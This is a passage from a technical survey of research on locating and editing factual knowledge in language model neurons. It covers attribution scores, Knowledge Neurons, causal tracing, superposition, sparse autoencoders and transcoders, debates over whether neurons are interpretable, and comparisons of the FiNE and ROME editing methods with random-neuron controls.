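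Computing a score separately for every neuron is slow. A researcher can instead scale all the activations in a layer together and get every neuron's score from the same gradients. The scores then add up to the effect of removing the whole layer, but a single score no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the answer's score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

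Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those neurons get relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. One backward pass scores every neuron, including those that act through later layers. But the rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the two neurons get 300 and −290. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator and need extra rules for attention and gated neurons, so the ranking depends partly on those choices.

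A contrastive score subtracts the neuron's score on a matched control prompt x′ from its score on the target prompt x:

dᵢ = sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x′)

Any of the scores above can serve as s. If the control is "The capital of France is", neuron 1's activation cancels out. So does the activation of a neuron that responds to every question about capitals, even if the model's answer depends on it. An unrelated control sentence would not cancel that neuron's activation, so the choice of control partly determines which neurons the researcher finds.

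### Knowledge Neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to edit facts through individual neurons. It used a 12-layer version of BERT with 36,864 neurons. BERT is an early Google model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. The study's 27,738 facts, covering 34 relations, came from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each relation in several ways.

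Dai and colleagues chose integrated gradients over methods that propagate the output backwards, a group that includes LRP. They cited an argument that those methods fail at least one of two conditions: an input that changes the output should get a non-zero score, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. They located each fact in three steps:

1. They scored the neurons at the blank on every prompt that expressed the fact, using 20 steps to approximate the integral.
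2. On each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score.
3. They kept only neurons that appeared for most of the fact's prompts, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt. On average, 4.13 neurons remained for each fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues used raw activation as the score instead, unrelated facts shared 1.92 neurons out of about four. Those neurons were also nearly as active on random text (2.24) as on text that expressed the fact (2.47), while the neurons found with integrated gradients averaged −0.02 on random text and 0.49 on text that expressed the fact.

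Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the neurons would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen by raw activation lowered the probability by about 1%.

To rewrite a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word embedding, t, from each chosen neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding, t′:

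vᵢ′ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

One study edited only neurons that belonged to fewer than 10% of the other facts with the same relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

This control doesn't show whether random neurons would have worked with larger or better-fitted changes. Dai and colleagues fixed the size of the change in advance, whereas ROME and FiNE fit the change to the target. A fixed change does little at a neuron that is barely active on the prompt, as a random neuron is likely to be.

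Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons identified most often across each relation's facts. For place of birth, BERT's perplexity roughly doubled on the relation's prompts and rose by 1.1% on other relations. For work location, it rose by 141% on the relation's prompts and 10.1% on other relations. They did not compare this with erasing random neurons.

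Knowledge Neurons has done poorly as an editing method on other models. Its low edit success on GPT-J in tests by Pan and colleagues is typical. In a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, its success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86% across two datasets and two models, GPT-J and Google's T5-XL.

### Three claims about location

Researchers often fail to distinguish between a neuron helping to produce an answer, storing the underlying fact, and being a place where an edit succeeds. A neuron can help produce an answer without storing the fact. For example, disabling the parts of the model that copy a fact to the end of the prompt removes the answer, but the fact remains in the weights. A successful edit at a neuron also doesn't show that the fact was stored there, because the edit may override a fact stored elsewhere.

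| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron takes part in producing the answer | Changing its activation changes the answer |
| The fact is stored there | Removing what the neuron contributes makes the fact hard to recover, even with other prompts or further training |
| It is the best place to edit | The same editing method, equally well tuned, does worse elsewhere |

The experiments with zeroed and doubled activations support only the claim that knowledge neurons take part in producing the answer.

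### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. The search found the same neuron for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". A second neuron came up for every pair with "these" or "those". By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

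Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear together rather than the grammatical rule. The effect was also weak. In the four grammar tests they reported, suppressing the chosen neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

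Niu and colleagues found similar limits in ROME. After an edit changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They therefore argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

The evidence from ROME does not settle where knowledge is stored. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" can have quite different keys, so a ROME edit to one may have little effect on the other, wherever the model stores its knowledge of dentists. The grammar results are a stronger objection because they show that having a small set of high-scoring neurons isn't unique to factual knowledge, but they don't rule out that such neurons also contribute to facts.

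### Does causal tracing predict where an edit will work?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether location predicts editing success for whole layers. They made two measurements for each of 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly, at several of the model's 28 layers.

The first measure, the tracing effect, was the share of the lost probability that causal tracing recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers. The second, the rewrite score, was the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that a ROME edit at that layer achieved. For example, an edit that raises this probability from 2% to 99% gains 97 of a possible 98 percentage points, so its score is about 99%.

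If an edit works best where the fact is stored, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success could be explained by the choice of layer and how much by the tracing effect. They repeated this for other editing goals, such as erasing a fact. The variant closest to causal tracing was Fact Forcing, in which the edit makes the model give the correct answer even when noise has corrupted the subject.

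| Goal, method and score | Explained by layer | By tracing effect | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, ROME, rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New fact, ROME, paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Erase a fact, ROME, rewrite score | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning five layers, rewrite score | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The first row makes the result look stronger than it is, because rewrite scores varied little within each layer. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variation probably comes from that one layer. The paraphrase scores are better evidence because they varied much more within each layer, and the tracing effect still explained only another 2.4 percentage points of the variation. The pattern also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for 74 facts that tracing had placed in just a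 few layers.

Hase and colleagues hypothesise that edits succeed away from the traced location because each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

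In their view, causal tracing does show where the model's activations carry a fact, but that is a different question from where to intervene. Tracing also helped Meng and colleagues pick the token to edit, and ROME works better at the subject's last token than at others. The choice of layer still matters on average, since it explains far more of the variation in edit success than the tracing effect does, but a researcher can find a good layer by trying edits at each one, without tracing individual facts. The experiments tested only layers, in two older models, so whether scores for single neurons predict edit success better remains open.

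### When random locations work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how a weak editing method can make a location look special, though it studies attention heads and truthfulness rather than neurons and facts. Wang and Veitch trained a small classifier on the output of each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

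Wang and Veitch first edited the heads by adding the average difference between true and false answers to their outputs. The selected heads clearly beat random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched an edit trained across all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked about as well as the edit across all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

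The result is relevant to Dai and colleagues' random-neuron control, which used the same fixed formula at every location. A fair comparison has to fit the best available edit at each location. It should also measure side effects, because edits at two locations may change an answer equally well but differ in what else they disturb.

### The case for locating facts

Defenders of localisation mostly accept that causal tracing is a poor guide and argue for better ways to locate facts. Pan and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of precision and propose scoring single neurons instead. They also compared the neurons FiNE selects with random ones.

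Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that tracing methods fail because they rely only on the model's output. These methods tend to select the parts that extract a fact into the answer and miss the parts that look it up. Editing the extraction step can change the usual answer, but a different kind of question may still retrieve the fact.

To find the lookup step, Guo and colleagues used a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. They trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for this method, they looked for MLP layers that affect the answer mainly through the extraction parts. They then fine-tuned only the selected layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned parts chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen parts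 of the same total size, and the whole model.

Guo and colleagues found that edits to Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were most robust when made in the lookup layers. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. The old answers also came back more slowly, or not at all, when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Editing parts chosen by output-based tracing often worked no better than editing the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. The two studies are consistent if location matters less for installing an answer than for removing the old one. Guo and colleagues selected entire MLP layers, so their study doesn't show that finer selection helps.

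A more direct test needs a model in which the storage location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by controlling which weights each text could change during training. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.

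Boglioni and colleagues then applied three methods to remove the details of some of the people. They scored each method's precision as the chance that a weight storing the unwanted details ranked higher for relevant change than one that did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, all three methods, including AlphaEdit, scored close to 0.5. The best scored 0.515 but suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the correct weights and scored 0.915. Success at changing the output was therefore almost unrelated to changing the right weights.

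The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the removed details. They trained the edited models on other people's data and prompted them repeatedly for the removed addresses. The method given the location leaked the fewest addresses, but the best ordinary method was equally resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers. The test also favours localisation by design, because normal training does not confine a fact to chosen weights. The chosen weights were scattered individually, so a selector that picks whole neurons could not have matched them exactly.

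Locations can also become out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the parts of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that mattered for a task moved during fine-tuning, even when the model already did the task well. Those in attention moved much more than those in the MLP layers. Chen and colleagues argue that locate-then-update methods have looked effective largely because researchers tested them on factual tasks, where the relevant MLP layers stay fairly stable. This matters less for a single fact edited straight after it is located than for long training runs, where the important parts may shift after the researcher has chosen them.

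Editing the correct location can still have side effects, because the same weights may serve other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods tested, models whose internal representations overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

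## Does each neuron do one job?

Changing a neuron's output vector changes its contribution on every input that activates it. If a neuron is active only in texts about Dublin, an editor can change it with little risk to other answers, but if it also helps the model write about tennis, the edit will affect that writing too. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to serve several unrelated purposes, and for years most believed that most neurons in language models were polysemantic. In late 2026, researchers argued in several studies that neurons are much less polysemantic than that, which would make them safer to edit, but others disputed the evidence.

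### Superposition

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across the neurons, nearly at right angles to the others. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent one concept by the activations (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions are exactly at right angles and the layer has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

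Now suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the three tests correctly give 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1. Errors therefore occur only when concepts appear together, so superposition should suit sparse concepts, which are absent from most inputs. Researchers at Anthropic showed in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition can arise during training when concepts are sparse.

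Superposition limits every edit to a layer's output weights, including ROME's. In the example, the three keys add up to zero, so for any update ΔW, the changes to the outputs for A, B and C must also add up to zero. If an editor changes the output for A by δ, the changes for B and C must add up to −δ. Editing more neurons, or a different neuron, only affects how this side effect is divided between B and C. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the overlaps between concepts can be much smaller, but the same constraint applies whenever one key is a combination of others.

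Some early evidence suggested that the amount of superposition varies within a model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) trained classifiers to detect features of the input from the activations of only k neurons, and varied k. If a classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. Across more than 100 features and seven models, they found that early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature each.

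Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the idea of superposition and now disputes it, recalls two results from 2023 that were more discouraging. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, a rater scored each neuron's interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was zero. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata started used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

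### Learned features

Many researchers responded by studying learned features instead of neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the first one's activations. Given a layer's key k, it computes a list of feature activations f and uses them to reconstruct k:

f = ReLU(Ek + b)

reconstruction = Df

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the vector b to minimise:

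‖k − Df‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and there are more features than neurons. In the example with three concepts, a successful autoencoder would learn three features, whose directions are the rows of the table. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

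These tools reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Learned features are also harder to use for editing, because they have to be translated into changes to the model's weights, whereas a neuron's output vector is already a column of those weights.

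Learned features also resemble neurons more than researchers had expected. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that closely copy one neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 57.9% of feature activations in the smallest model tested and 82.8% in the largest. When they retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, about 94% of the copies had a close match in the new version, compared with about 9% of the other features. Those other features may therefore depend more on how the transcoder was trained than on the model's structure.

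The same study found that neurons are less specific than features. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder to tell apart over the full range of activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copied feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. Editing that neuron would therefore also affect many tokens on which the feature is inactive.

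Transcoder features represented particular two-word phrases much better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for features and almost never for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, it contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases for neurons. Someone trying to change how a model uses one phrase will therefore often find no neuron for that phrase alone.

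### The case for clean neurons

Some researchers had already begun tracing a model's computations directly through its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this took no more units than tracing them through sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detected a V shape common to both. After changes to the architecture, but not to the network's size or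 training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. The essay's rough estimates are that 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Counting poles separately suits the study of gated neurons, which add their output vector at one pole and subtract it at the other. However, both poles share that vector, so a permanent change to it affects both. A neuron whose poles each have one job may therefore still have two jobs for editing purposes, unless one pole is rarely active.

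The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands from a core. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many of these weak activations a researcher includes.

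A neuron can complicate an edit even if the concepts it covers are related. According to Cammarata, a network with less room uses one neuron for many kinds of car rather than combining unrelated concepts. That neuron's job is easy to describe, but using it to change a fact about one kind of car will affect the others. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a different account of networks that are short of neurons. It proves that the best code gives each concept its own neuron if the data consist of sparse, distinct concepts and activations cannot be negative. But if there are too few neurons, the best code spreads concepts across them, much as superposition predicts.

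Several researchers were sceptical of the essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In coverage summarised by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's objection is about understanding a whole model, but an edit could be precise even if researchers knew only what the edited neurons did.

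### Goodfire's tests

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers ranked the neurons in the experts that the model used and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

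A neuron edit spills over to other inputs in proportion to the neuron's activation on them. If the neuron is strongly active on the target, its weak activations on unrelated text do little harm. But if its activation on the target is only 0.5, an input that activates it at 10 receives 20 times the intended change. A neuron with one clear job is therefore a good place for an edit only if the edit concerns that job.

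Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by tracing which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. Two very different texts could therefore belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

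1. A judge model used the description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
2. A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When these predictions replaced the activations of a zeroed neuron, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
3. A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

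The first test is fairly easy because random text is usually about a different subject. A harder test would use text on the same subject that leaves the neuron inactive. The second test is the most relevant to editing because it measures how well a description accounts for the neuron's effect on the model. An editor could use descriptions that score well on this test to check in advance which other texts a change is likely to affect.

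### What a neuron writes

Most earlier work judged neurons by the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpreted these output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes to a network's activations at one point alter them at another. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens approximates the effects of later layers, which are left out when an output vector is simply multiplied by the unembedding, as Geva and colleagues did.

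Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output suggests it has one job, promoting "John". An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

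The example also shows why the 1% figure doesn't estimate how often an edit would have side effects. If an editor rewrites this neuron's output vector to promote "Luke" as the author of the fourth Gospel, the neuron will also promote "Luke" in answers about the password cracker, even though it never wrote two concepts at once. An editor needs to know how many unrelated inputs use the neuron's output, which Shone and Dunlap's figure doesn't measure. The figure is more reassuring about zeroing, because zeroing a neuron that writes one concept usually removes only that concept from what the layer adds.

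### Replies from other researchers

Goodfire measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

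| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These figures don't show whether each neuron has one job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a single role. But they suggest that editing one neuron might affect many tokens, because a model that keeps 21.5% of its neurons on the average token keeps the average neuron on 21.5% of tokens. Some neurons are surely much more selective, and the test picks neurons by strength, whether or not each one matters. Still, an editor cannot assume that a neuron is inactive outside the texts that define its main job.

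inneratom-ai also questioned the headline figure. The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it intact. Once the shared expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. An expert that receives only certain kinds of token has neurons that look specialised on those tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

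Another objection is that the results depend on the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be tested on unusual text, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. testingthewaters proposes these tests but gives no evidence that the descriptions fail. However, Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. This matters for permanent edits because they act on every kind of text, including kinds that nobody used to describe the neuron.

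### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that a single neuron's output vector can change who a model says it is. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Normally the model replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

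To push neuron n in layer L, the creators added a multiple of its output vector vₙ to the residual stream h after that layer:

h → h + c vₙ, where c = ±α r / ‖vₙ‖

Here r is the median length of the residual stream after that layer on the prompt. Dividing by the length of vₙ gives the added vector a fixed length of αr. The creators started with α = 1.25, which made the added vector longer than the typical residual stream. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the largest α that gave a coherent reply.

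A push of this size is far outside a neuron's normal role as one of thousands of terms in a sum. It also doesn't depend on the neuron's activation, so it acts like a constant added to the layer's bias. The library therefore shows what output vectors can make the model do, not what the neurons usually do. The creators pushed only in neurons' directions, so their results don't show how many personas random vectors of the same length would produce.

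The library has other limits. It is based on one prompt, and a neuron might have different effects on others. Under strong pushes, changing only how the prompts were batched changed about a third of replies. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when rerun in three batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them.

The results fit those of Shone and Dunlap (2026), who found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

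### Facts spread over many neurons

Changing one neuron may be enough to change what a model calls itself, but in Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap think a fact can be distributed across a model and still be readable.

This makes removing a fact harder than overriding it. Suppose that 50 neurons each raise the score of "Dublin" by 0.2, and that "Dublin" leads the next answer, "Cork", by 4. If later layers change nothing, zeroing one neuron reduces the lead to 3.8, and an editor would have to zero 20 to eliminate it. But the editor can close the gap with a single neuron whose activation is 2, by adding a vector to its output weights that raises the score of "Cork" by 2 per unit of activation. The other neurons still raise the score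 of "Dublin", so the old answer may return on prompts that don't activate the edited neuron.

Facts distributed across many neurons are also hard for selectors that score one neuron at a time. If no single neuron matters much, each gets a low score, and small errors can decide which ones rank highest. Removing the fact then requires changing a larger group of neurons, which also affects whatever else those neurons do.

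Because those neurons represent related concepts, the side effects should mostly involve related facts. If some of the neurons behind "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" represent Ireland and others represent capital cities, changing them could affect the model's answers about Irish history or the capital of France. Tests on randomly chosen facts would mostly miss these errors. A relation specificity test would detect the errors about Ireland, but other countries' capitals would need a separate test.

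## Are single factual edits more precise when confined to chosen neurons?

Researchers have changed a fact by editing about 20 chosen neurons, and their edits preserved other facts about the same subject roughly twice as often as ROME does. Most of that advantage remains when they pick the neurons at random. Choosing the right neurons mainly helps the edit carry over to other names for the subject. The best evidence comes from FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), a method by Pan and colleagues, and from experiments in which they removed or replaced one part of it at a time.

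### How FiNE edits a fact

FiNE scores every neuron by how much it directly contributes to each token of the old answer, then keeps the top five per token. One test edit changes the citizenship of Pooja Hegde, an Indian actress, from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. In GPT-J, the highest-scoring neuron for this fact is in layer 17, and its output vector promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai".

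FiNE then learns a vector zᵢ for each chosen neuron and adds it to the neuron's output vector:

vᵢ′ = vᵢ + zᵢ

Gradient descent adjusts all these vectors together to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_edit + α L_KL + β L_pen

- L_edit is the negative log-probability of the new answer after the prompt. It is 4.6 when the new answer has a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when the probability reaches 90%.
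- L_KL is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions at the earlier tokens of the same prompt, such as what follows "The next host city of the".
- L_pen is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the new answer again straight after giving it once. It discourages repetition.

Pan and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 10. They train for at most 50 steps and stop early if the new answer reaches a probability of 90%.

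The L_KL term in this loss covers only the words of the edit's own prompt, and no term covers other facts about the subject. Removing L_KL lowered relation specificity on Llama 2 only from 92.6% to 92.3%, so FiNE's locality must come mostly from where it edits and how it fits the change.

FiNE also leaves the last three layers unedited. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits to these layers in Llama 2, relation specificity fell to 75.5% and fluency fell by about a quarter, to 408. Changes in the last layers affect predictions almost directly, which may be why editing a few neurons there can make the model repeat itself.

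### FiNE compared with ROME

Pan and colleagues tested FiNE on WikiData-counterfact, a set of deliberately false facts about well-known people and things. The table also includes their control that trains the same kind of edit on randomly chosen neurons.

| Model and method | Edit success | Relation specificity | Aliases of the subject | Reasoning from the new fact | Other valid answers kept | Fluency |
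|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 29.2% | 33.1% | 600 |
| GPT-J, FiNE | 99.8% | 84.2% | 90.6% | 37.4% | 54.2% | 546 |
| GPT-J, FiNE with random neurons | 85.6% | 85.0% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 63.8% | 589 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 98.7% | 49.1% | 72.2% | 35.1% | 40.5% | 577 |
| Llama 2 7B, FiNE | 99.9% | 92.6% | 89.8% | 41.5% | 65.0% | 542 |
| Llama 2 7B, FiNE with random neurons | 98.9% | 89.4% | 73.9% | 34.6% | 72.8% | 561 |
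| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.4% | 41.9% | 74.6% | 34.5% | 31.5% | 591 |
| Llama 3 8B, FiNE | 100% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 38.3% | 63.0% | 567 |
| Llama 3 8B, FiNE with random neurons | 100% | 84.1% | 79.0% | 35.2% | 54.7% | 557 |

The column "other valid answers kept" covers questions with several correct answers, such as what a person's occupation is when they have more than one. After an edit changes one answer, the model should still give the others.

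FiNE installs nearly every fact, as ROME does, but it preserves far more of the subject's other attributes. In one example, Pan and colleagues edited Llama 2 to say that the actress Jean Smart is a cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model said she was born in Hradec Kralove and was a Czech citizen. After the FiNE edit, it still said she was born in Seattle and was an American citizen. ROME seems to have changed the model's whole picture of Smart to fit a cello teacher.

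A similar error followed an edit that made Galician the official language of the Soviet Union. After the edit with ROME, Llama 2 named A Coruña, a city in Galicia, as the Soviet capital, while with FiNE it still named Moscow. The benchmark counts the changed capital as damage. An editor who wants to change one fact would not expect the capital to move, although one could argue that a country whose official language is Galician might well have its capital in Galicia.

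All three models scored lower on fluency after FiNE edits than after ROME edits, which means their replies were more repetitive. FiNE also improved scores only slightly on a separate test of logical consequences. GPT-J, for example, answered 17.5% of these questions correctly after FiNE edits, compared with 14.8% before editing and 16.1% after ROME edits.

In Llama 2, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights per fact, while ROME changes about 45 million. But FiNE's changes are less constrained. ROME fits one vector of 4,096 numbers, and a fixed formula determines how much of it each neuron gets, whereas FiNE fits a separate vector of that length for each chosen neuron.

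### What the random neurons show

The random-neuron control suggests that FiNE's higher relation specificity has little to do with which neurons it selects. On Llama 2, FiNE scores 43.5 percentage points higher than ROME, and editing random neurons instead scores 40.3 points higher than ROME, or 93% of FiNE's gain. On Llama 3, random neurons achieve 87% of the gain. On GPT-J, they do slightly better than the selected ones.

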